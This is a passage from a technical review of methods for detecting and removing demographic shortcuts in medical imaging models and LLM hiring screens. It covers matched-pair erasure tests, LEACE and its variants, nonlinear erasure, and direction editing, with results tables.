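*E* = *Δ*<sub>matched</sub> − average of *Δ*<sub>matched</sub> over 20 shuffles

Both values are negative when erasure lowers accuracy. The effect of removing shuffled directions is subtracted because removing any two directions can lower accuracy. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, removing the age and sex directions lowered accuracy on matched pairs by 0.0232, but removing the shuffled directions lowered it by 0.0236. None of the loss was therefore specific to age or sex, so it isn't evidence of an overlap.

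Sharma calls a result an overlap if the average excess is at least 0.001 in size and the excess is negative in at least 18 of the 20 pairings.

### Results in 12 settings

Sharma applied the test to six foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images and reused for other tasks. RETFound and Dual-IFM were trained on retinal photographs, RAD-DINO on chest X-rays, and the DINOv2 models on everyday photographs. The eye images for the test came from ODIR-5K, where 316 of 6,713 eyes had glaucoma, and PAPILA, where 87 of 420 did. The chest X-rays came from the NIH's public collection. The number in brackets in the table is how many of the 20 pairings gave a negative excess.

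| Disease and data | Model | Erasure cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.0080 (19) | −0.0003 (10) |
| | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.0010 (9) | −0.0009 (10) |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.0030 (13) | +0.0005 (9) |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 (1) | not run |
| | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 (8) | not run |
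| | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 (1) | not run |
| Cardiomegaly, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.0017 (18) | +0.0005 (5) |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.026 | −0.0059 (20) | 0.0000 (8) |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.0080 (20) | −0.0002 (12) |
| Effusion, NIH | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 (2) | +0.0004 (1) |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.022 | −0.0004 (18) | −0.0004 (17) |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.016 | 0.0000 (9) | +0.0003 (2) |

Removing age and sex significantly lowered accuracy in all 12 settings, although the result for DINOv2 on ODIR-5K is not significant after correction for multiple tests. After matching, no excess was larger than 0.005, which Sharma gives as the smallest effect the test can detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 drops in accuracy.

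The performance losses were largest on PAPILA because of how the hospital recruited its patients. Kovalyk and colleagues took the glaucoma patients from a specialist clinic and the healthy controls from primary care. Of the 333 healthy eyes, 60 belonged to people under 47, but none of the glaucoma eyes did. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising age. Once Sharma matched patients on age, the performance loss disappeared. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched pairs with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned more than age.

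In four other cases, matching on age alone would have led an auditor to attribute the result to biology. It left a consistent excess for RETFound on ODIR-5K and for all three cardiomegaly models. Matching on sex as well removed the excess, which suggests that the classifiers had been using sex as a clue. However, the count of four depends on the 0.001 cut-off, because RAD-DINO's excess of 0.0017 is too small to interpret if the test can only resolve 0.005.

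A simpler check would have led to the same mistake. Sharma also measured the erasure cost within three age bands, reasoning that a shortcut based on age would mostly help to distinguish patients in different bands. On ODIR-5K, 0.018 of RETFound's 0.022 cost arose within the bands. This is consistent with an overlap, but a sex shortcut would produce the same pattern, since each band contains men and women.

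The PAPILA results are the least certain. Only 79 pairs were available, too few to match on sex, and RETFound's excess ranged from −0.006 to +0.041 depending on the pairing. The 0.005 resolution comes from experiments on larger datasets, so it can't apply here. Two of the chest X-ray results are also inconclusive under Sharma's rule, because the excess was negative in more than 10 but fewer than 18 pairings, but it was tiny in both cases.

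Matching on age and sex does not remove other shortcuts. If patients with an enlarged heart were more often X-rayed on a particular machine, the classifier could still use traces of that machine in the images. Equipment differences are less of a concern for PAPILA, where every photograph came from the same model of camera at one hospital. Neither eye dataset records ethnicity, and Sharma did not test race or insurance status on the X-rays, so it isn't known how the test would perform on these attributes.

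### Would the test have found an overlap?

A result of "no overlap" means little unless the test can detect overlap when it exists. Sharma therefore altered real data so that the right answer was known in advance.

In one experiment, Sharma chose younger controls from ODIR-5K, which widened the average age gap between people with and without glaucoma from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's full performance loss nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess after age matching hardly changed (−0.006 and −0.005), as it should when only the shortcut has been strengthened.

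In another, Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the activations of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease made them "look older" to the classifier whatever their age. The shift is in standard deviations:

| | Shift | Full cost | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, glaucoma | 0 | −0.022 | +0.001 |
| | 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
| | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 |
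| DINOv2-L, cardiomegaly | 0 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| | 0.25 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

The test was much more sensitive on the chest X-rays. There, a planted overlap that added 0.025 to the full cost produced an excess of 0.010, about 50 times the real excess for the same model. An overlap therefore probably doesn't explain much of that model's cost.

The glaucoma result is less convincing. A planted overlap that added 0.059 to RETFound's full performance loss produced an excess of only 0.004, which is below the test's resolution. RETFound's actual loss on ODIR-5K was 0.022, so the test would probably have missed an overlap even if it accounted for the whole loss. Sharma attributes this to the classifier's ability to rebuild much of the erased signal from other directions. The sample may also matter, because the age direction is harder to estimate from 632 matched eyes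 than from 6,713. The test detected nothing in a different version of the experiment, where the label itself depended on position along the age direction.

The test can also report an overlap that isn't there. Sharma created artificial disease labels that depended on patients' true age and on a random direction unrelated to age or sex. The test falsely reported an overlap in three of six attempts for DINOv2 and in none for RETFound. The false excesses reached about 0.005, which is the basis for the stated resolution. That figure is only a rough guide, because a false excess reached 0.006 when Sharma tightened the matching to one year. Labels unrelated to age or sex produced no false alarms in 12 attempts.

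### When using age is justified

Sharma counts any use of the association between age and disease as a shortcut, whether the association comes from how a hospital recruited patients or from a real difference in risk. But age is a genuine risk factor for glaucoma, so using it may be justified, as with sex in the heart classifier.

The results for cataract show how hard it is to tell a shortcut from shared biology. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012 on all patients and by almost nothing on matched pairs, which meets Sharma's definition of a shortcut. Yet Sharma presents cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, because the classifiers still detected it in matched pairs with an AUC of about 0.96. They evidently relied very little on age, but the same could be said of some settings Sharma counts as shortcuts.

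Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect of the attribute that changes the model's fairness without considerably improving its performance. Under this definition, a model can use age when doing so helps its predictions, but the auditor has to decide how much improvement is enough.

The auditor also has to check whether the improvement would hold for the patients the model will serve. In PAPILA, 42% to 47% of eyes from people aged 70 and over had glaucoma, whereas in the general population one in ten people over 80 has it. A model that learned the PAPILA rates would overestimate the risk for older people in ordinary screening, even though using age makes it more accurate on PAPILA.

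### Auditing from scores, and after fine-tuning

A hospital may see only a model's scores and not its activations. For this case, Sharma proposes two measures. The first, *ρ*, is the rank correlation between the score and age among people without the disease. The second is the drop in AUC when the auditor keeps only age-matched pairs:

*D* = AUC on all patients − AUC on matched pairs

For glaucoma, *ρ* was 0.26 to 0.30 on PAPILA and 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K. For the X-ray models, it was 0.16 to 0.27.

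Sharma argues that a real link between age and disease can't explain a correlation between age and scores among people who don't have the disease. But healthy ageing thins the same nerve layers as glaucoma, so a model that measured only nerve thinning would give older healthy people higher scores. These measures can show that scores depend on age, but, as Sharma acknowledges, they don't show why.

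To see what the high scores reflected, an ophthalmologist examined photographs of 20 healthy PAPILA eyes without knowing their scores or the patients' ages. The patients whose eyes had the ten highest RETFound scores were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, but cup size was about the same in both groups. This is consistent with the model using age as a shortcut, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a modest difference in cup size. The high-scoring photographs were also of poorer quality, so the model may have been responding partly to blur or haze.

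Because a hospital would normally fine-tune a model before using it, Sharma also retrained the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks on each eye dataset, three times with different seeds:

| | AUC | Correlation of score with age, *ρ* | Drop after matching, *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
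| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning nearly doubled the correlation with age while the AUC stayed the same. Subtracting *D* from the AUC gives the AUC among people of similar age, which fell from about 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.74. The model became worse at recognising glaucoma itself and offset this by relying more on age. On ODIR-5K, accuracy improved as much in matched pairs as overall. ODIR-5K is both larger and less confounded by age than PAPILA, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations for the different result. Either way, an auditor should repeat the test after fine-tuning instead of relying on results for the original model.

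### Encoding strength does not predict reliance

Sharma's results suggest that auditors can't judge how much a model relies on an attribute by how strongly the model encodes it. On PAPILA, a probe explained 65% of the variation in age from RETFound's activations and 34% from DINOv2's, but removing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more than RETFound's.

Kim and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared 24 patient characteristics in chest X-ray models. Heart failure was harder to read from the activations (AUC 0.77) than sex, but removing it lowered diagnostic accuracy most, by 0.018. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly a characteristic is associated with a finding in the data, was a better guide to how much predictions depended on each characteristic. The size of this association explained 51% of the variation. An auditor can calculate odds ratios before examining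 the model and use them to decide what to test first, but they don't distinguish shortcuts from shared biology. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid around the lungs, so much of its effect on predictions may be biological.

Brown and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they compared models that encoded age to the same degree. Among models from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and 47% per decade when they were biased.

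Some encoding doesn't depend on training. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an early version of their X-ray study, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) could predict race from an untrained network with random weights, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) suggests preventing shortcuts with methods such as ShorT instead of forcing models to stop encoding demographic groups.

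*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* provides the main counter-evidence. Among the many models trained for each task, those that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82. This is consistent with the other results because these models shared the same training data. Brown and colleagues found a similar correlation among models trained on their biased data. Encoding strength may therefore help a developer choose between models trained on the same data, but it is a poor way to compare different attributes or datasets.

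How strongly a model encodes demographics doesn't predict every harm. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found almost no relationship between how strongly a chest X-ray model encoded a patient's demographics and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient's images were in the training data. Removing demographic information left this privacy risk unchanged but narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the model called sick patients healthy.

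### What the dictionary added

The matched test treats age as one direction and doesn't show which visual patterns encode it. To look for these patterns, Sharma trained a TopK SAE with 8,192 features on each of the three retinal models, using the ODIR-5K images. In RETFound, 7 of the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma were also among the 20 that best predicted age. The overlap was 6 features in Dual-IFM and 2 in DINOv2, compared with at most 0.3 expected by chance.

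The matched test found no overlap, although this looks like evidence of one. The results differ partly because the chance figure is too low. Sharma calculated it by shuffling demographics among patients, which also removes the real association between age and glaucoma. The glaucoma patients were about five years older on average, so some features could rank highly for both age and glaucoma even without an overlap. Ranking the glaucoma features on age-matched pairs would avoid this. A classifier can also draw on many features at once, so it may not need the ones that mix age and disease.

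The dictionary was more informative about PAPILA. Two of the five features that best predicted glaucoma there were also among the five that best predicted age, and another of the five glaucoma features was the strongest age feature on ODIR-5K. These three features are good candidates for the source of the shortcut. To confirm this, an auditor would ablate them and check whether the scores of healthy older people fall.

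The same ophthalmologist also reviewed 19 RETFound features, chosen because they predicted glaucoma, three other eye conditions or age. The ophthalmologist saw the six images that most activated each feature, without knowing what the feature predicted, and judged 13 of the 19 clinically meaningful. Four of the six rejected features responded to the border of the photograph or to its quality. One of these predicted myopia well, so it would have ranked high if features were ranked by accuracy alone.

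Only one ophthalmologist judged the features, so it isn't clear how many of these judgements a second specialist would share. For example, the ophthalmologist rejected a cataract feature that responded to haze, but a cataract clouds the lens, so haze may be a real sign of one. A clinically meaningful feature can also still be a shortcut. The optic disc changes with age as well as with glaucoma, so a feature that responds to it could make sense to a specialist and still raise the scores of healthy older people.

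## Removing the attribute: erasure, direction editing and feature ablation

If an auditor concludes that a model shouldn't be using an attribute, the developer can retrain it on better data. A hospital or employer that has bought a finished model usually can't retrain it, but may be able to change its activations while it runs. Concept erasure edits the activations so that a class of classifiers can no longer recover the attribute. Direction editing moves every activation to a neutral point along the attribute's direction. Feature ablation switches off chosen dictionary features, as in the earlier audits. With a language model, the easiest option is to leave the activations unchanged and add a prompt instruction to ignore the attribute.

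### From repeated projection to equal means

An early erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then deletes the classifier's direction from every activation. According to *Null It Out* (2020), one round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. The developer trains a new classifier on the edited activations, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than chance.

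Removing an attribute in repeated rounds can destroy a lot of useful information. *LEACE* (2023) reports an attempt to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the 768-dimensional activations of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted only 17 dimensions.

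The repeated method needs many rounds because a classifier's direction usually differs from the line joining the groups' average activations. Deleting the classifier's direction leaves some of the difference between those averages, which the next classifier can use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deleted the line between the averages instead. One such projection removed gender information from word representations about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and changed the similarities between other words less.

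### How LEACE works

LEACE rests on a theorem: linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute *Z* exactly when every group has the same mean activation,

*E*[*x* | *Z* = *a*] = *E*[*x* | *Z* = *b*]

Here, "learn nothing" means that for every convex loss, including the usual losses for logistic and linear regression, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess. A classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean activation. If the groups share a mean, the classifier makes the same prediction for both at that point, so it can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight in the direction of the difference lowers the loss of a logistic regression.

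Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean of all activations. The matrix *W* rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. *P* keeps only the part of the result that varies with the attribute, and *W*<sup>+</sup> reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, this simplifies to

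*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* × [*d*<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>(*x* − *μ*)] / [*d*<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>*d*]

where *d* is the difference between the two group means and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation therefore moves along the line joining the means, by an amount that depends on the activation alone. The developer needs people's recorded attribute to fit the formula but not to apply it.

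### A case with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two groups of equal size, with means at (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). The overall covariance is the identity matrix, so each neuron has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated. Then *μ* = (0, 0) and *d* = (1.2, 0), and the formula gives

*r*(*x*) = (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) − (1.2, 0) × *x*<sub>1</sub>/1.2 = (0, *x*<sub>2</sub>)

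LEACE sets the first neuron's value to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If the neurons had a correlation of 0.5, LEACE would replace the first value with 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, its best linear estimate from the second. The average squared change in the activations would then be 0.75, compared with 1 if the value were set to zero.

Now suppose the second neuron is always 0.5 or −0.5 in one group and 1.32 or −1.32 in the other, with both signs equally common. Its mean is zero in both groups, so a logistic regression trained on it does no better than chance (AUC 0.5). But its absolute value always identifies the group, and a small neural network could easily learn to check whether that value is above 1.

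Even a linear score can treat the groups differently after LEACE. A model that flagged everyone whose second value was above 1 would flag half of one group and nobody in the other. LEACE equalizes the groups' average scores, but not necessarily their flag rates at every threshold. This guarantee also holds only for the data used for fitting, so a linear probe may do slightly better than chance on new people.

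### What happens to a classifier after LEACE

*LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations for Bias in Bios, using all 28 professions. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in sensitivity between men and women, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

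Most of the gap came back even though gender was no longer linearly readable across the whole dataset. This is probably because the gap is between men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalises only the overall means for men and women. Female and male nurses can still have different average activations, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

Later layers can restore what an edit removes from an earlier one, so the LEACE paper also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations already edited at the earlier layers. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between neurons raised it to 3.24, while deleting random directions had no visible effect. An auditor who used the cruder eraser would have greatly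 overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

### Sex survives in chest X-rays, but age gaps shrink

Askari and Golnari measured how much a non-linear probe can recover after erasure. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the activations of two frozen image models on CheXpert. One was RAD-DINO, which Sharma also tested, and the other was BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions. They then trained a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer to recover each attribute.

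| AUC before → after LEACE | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |

Erasing sex from RAD-DINO barely changed how well the small network could predict it. The linear probe could also still predict sex to some extent, perhaps because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to single images but trained the probes on each patient's average.

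The edit still changed the diagnoses. Askari and Golnari trained small networks to detect disease from the erased activations and measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients a model labels healthy. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The average diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

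These disease networks could in principle have recovered the remaining age information, as the small probes did. But they weren't trained to predict age itself, so they may have relied mainly on the age information that was easiest to extract.

The improvement varied by group and model. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, that gap hardly changed. The confidence intervals are based on only three training runs.

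### Non-linear erasure and its cost

To defeat a small network as well, an eraser has to match the groups' whole distributions, including their spread and shape. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD. It searches for a projection that keeps *r* dimensions and makes the two groups overlap as closely as possible. It measures the remaining difference as

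(average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

The similarity of two activations is close to 1 when they are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. The total is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The version that worked best runs LEACE and then searches for more dimensions to delete. In the two-neuron case, it would have to delete the second neuron too, which would leave nothing.

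On the same kind of biographies, LEOPARD reduced BERT's activations to 150 dimensions. A small network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 350 dimensions reduced profession accuracy only to 72.7% and still narrowed the sensitivity gap between men and women from 0.156 to 0.104. A developer who mainly wants fairer decisions may therefore not need to erase gender completely.

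*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a newer method that loses less other information when it removes an attribute. It trains an encoder to compress each activation and a decoder to rebuild it. The decoder also receives the attribute, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, and a penalty discourages it from doing so. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, profession accuracy was still about 74%. With Obliviator, the best earlier method in the comparison, profession accuracy was 61% when the method used profession labels and 56% when it didn't.

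Simai and colleagues prove that this removes the attribute completely and keeps everything else, but only if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed activation is independent of the attribute. Training doesn't guarantee either. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. In simulations, small violations of this assumption did little damage, but in an audit the violation can be large. If a disease is more common in older people, information about the disease is also information about age, so no eraser can remove all the information about age without losing some about the disease.

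### Overall erasure and erasure within each outcome

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict also affects linear erasure. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and a linear score averages 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy people in both groups. Among people with the same diagnosis, the average score doesn't differ by group. But the overall averages are 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B, and LEACE has to make them equal.

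It could do this by lowering every score in group A by 0.2. Sick people would then average 0.8 in group A and 1 in group B, so people with the same diagnosis would have different average scores in the two groups. Sick people in group A would also be harder to tell from healthy people in group B, because the gap between their average scores would shrink from 1 to 0.8.

In general, let *β* be the difference in prevalence between the groups, here 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If a score's average depends only on the diagnosis, its overall averages differ between the groups by

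*β* × (average score of sick people − average score of healthy people)

Overall erasure requires this to be zero. So when *β* isn't zero, either the score has the same average for sick and healthy people, or its average differs between groups among people with the same diagnosis. The activations therefore can't satisfy both kinds of erasure and keep a linear signal for the disease. This is the linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates.

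The diagnosis also reveals something about the group without any help from the activations. If we draw one person from each group at random and guess that a sick person is from group A, the AUC is

1/2 + |*β*|/2

or 0.60 in the example. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. If the activations add nothing about group membership beyond the diagnosis, no attack on them can exceed it. An attack that stays below the ceiling proves much less, because the activations may still separate the groups among people with the same diagnosis.

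Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the group means separately among sick and healthy people. It uses the LEACE formula, but *P* covers two directions, one for the difference between groups among sick people and one for the difference among healthy people. Fitting requires each person's attribute and diagnosis. The developer can then apply the same edit to everyone without either label.

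### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals a patient's treatment history because doctors often use one to treat the condition. It is a well-known shortcut, though not a protected attribute. About 88% of images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so *β* was about 0.77 and the ceiling was 0.886.

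| AUC with RAD-DINO activations | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The LEACE version would have passed a standard audit. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem guarantees, and the attack on all patients stayed below the ceiling. But an attack given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

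This limited protection reduced the linear classifier's AUC for telling treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition from 0.949 to 0.614, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated ones. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the total loss and revealed no more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Small networks lost little with either eraser because they could still recover most of the information, as could a non-linear attacker.

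He and colleagues also tested an existing method that uses each patient's recorded attribute to subtract the average difference between groups. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier to detect than in the original activations, raising the small network's AUC by 0.066 to 0.142. The average difference between patients with and without a tube is largely the effect of the pneumothorax, so subtracting it from everyone with a tube shifts those without a pneumothorax to an unusual position, which can reveal that they have a tube.

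The evidence for TC-LEACE is limited. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so one of the method's two directions is a rough estimate. TC-LEACE was also tested on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Its advantage appeared only for strongly associated pairs, and its average advantage over all pairs was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

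A linear classifier can therefore lose accuracy after overall erasure simply because the attribute and the disease are associated, which is one reason Sharma repeats the erasure on matched patients. The choice of eraser depends on whether the label is fair. If the label reflects unequal treatment, as in the earlier example of scan orders, TC-LEACE preserves the resulting difference as if it were legitimate.

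### Hiring decisions with realistic context

Direction editing is meant only to change a model's behaviour, and it lacks the guarantee that concept erasure usually gives about what classifiers can recover. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies direction editing to language models that screen job applicants. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias in simple tests.

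Karvonen and Marks repeated such tests on real CVs from the information technology sector, changing only names or other signals of race and gender. With any of four anti-bias instructions in the prompt, the models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In other tests, they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, even with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt. When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

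The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused them, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. In three commercial models, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they added the top-10% rule. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

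Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models tended to favour candidates from the historically Black colleges, so the college names worked as proxies for race. Removing names from CVs would therefore not remove the bias.

### Editing the race and gender directions

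Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. At each layer, their method has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each group, such as the White and Black versions of the scenarios.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by that neuron's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b*.
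4. When the model reads a new CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint: *v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*.

The model applies the last step for race and gender at every token in every layer. Suppose the two averages lie at 4 and 2 along the race direction. The midpoint is 3, so an activation at 4.5 moves to 3, as does every other activation. Setting the value to zero would also make the activations equal along this direction but, like feature ablation, can produce abnormal activations. In early tests, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

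This edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee even on the data that produced the directions. Dividing by the standard deviations turns *u* slightly away from the line between the two averages, so the edit can leave some difference between the averages.

The method nevertheless worked in every setting Karvonen and Marks tested on the four open models, with gaps typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It worked even in the college test, although the artificial scenarios had signalled race through names and explicit statements, not colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but the success of a race direction suggests the models were using college names as a signal of race.

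Karvonen and Marks measured the capability cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. The loss of 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B is large enough that a developer would want to test other tasks before using the edit. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model through its website can't apply it.

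### Weaker transfer in small models

Nguyen and Tan had less success transferring a race edit from one prompt to another. They asked Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B to accept or reject invented applicants for university places and jobs, whose names suggested one of four races. For each set of qualifications, they took the standard deviation of the model's yes-or-no decisions on four applicants, one from each race. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations multiplied by 100, so it runs from 0 to 50.

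Instructions often made matters worse. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6 for admissions and from 8.6 to 20.3 for hiring. Several other instructions made it reject every job applicant, which gives a bias score of zero but makes the model useless for hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then searched for a race subspace, a set of 500 directions among the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's activations. They trained the subspace so that copying its values from one applicant to another would change the decision in the same way as swapping the names. In the best layers, this worked for 84% to 85% of test pairs. To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. The score fell by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring.

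The admissions result was partly an overcorrection. Before the edit, Gemma accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Afterward, it accepted 58% and 63%. Deleting the subspace instead of averaging it lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made Gemma reject everyone in the hiring task.

The next test was whether the subspace from the admissions prompt would work elsewhere:

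| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the transfer to hiring clearly succeeded. With the bulleted list, the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%, which left little room for acceptance rates to differ by race. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation reduced the score almost as much (to 5.1), so the reduction wasn't specific to the race subspace. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

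The two hiring studies differ in too many ways to tell why one edit transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and edited one direction per attribute in every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited a quarter of the dimensions in a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. Their search also favored any directions that changed the decision, so the subspace may have captured how Gemma produces its decision on that prompt as well as how it represents race. Developers should retest an edit whenever the prompt changes, and check acceptance rates as well as gaps.

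### Choosing between the methods

Erasure and direction editing work on the whole activation, so they can remove information that a dictionary leaves in its error term. However, a reviewer can't read what they remove. If asthma is more common among Medicaid patients, the difference between the average activations of Medicaid and privately insured patients includes some information about asthma, and editing along that difference removes it too. With feature ablation, a reviewer can remove a feature for Medicaid paperwork and keep the asthma feature. SHIFT improved the profession classifier this way without gender labels.

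Prompting is worth trying first because it takes little effort, and in the clinical tasks it narrowed racial gaps more than feature ablation did. But the hiring and admissions results show that a developer can't assume an instruction will keep working in a new context. Checking any method requires records of people whose attribute is known, or pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute.

| Method | Labels needed to apply it | Guarantee | Accuracy cost | Can a person see what it removes? |
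|---|---|---|---|---|
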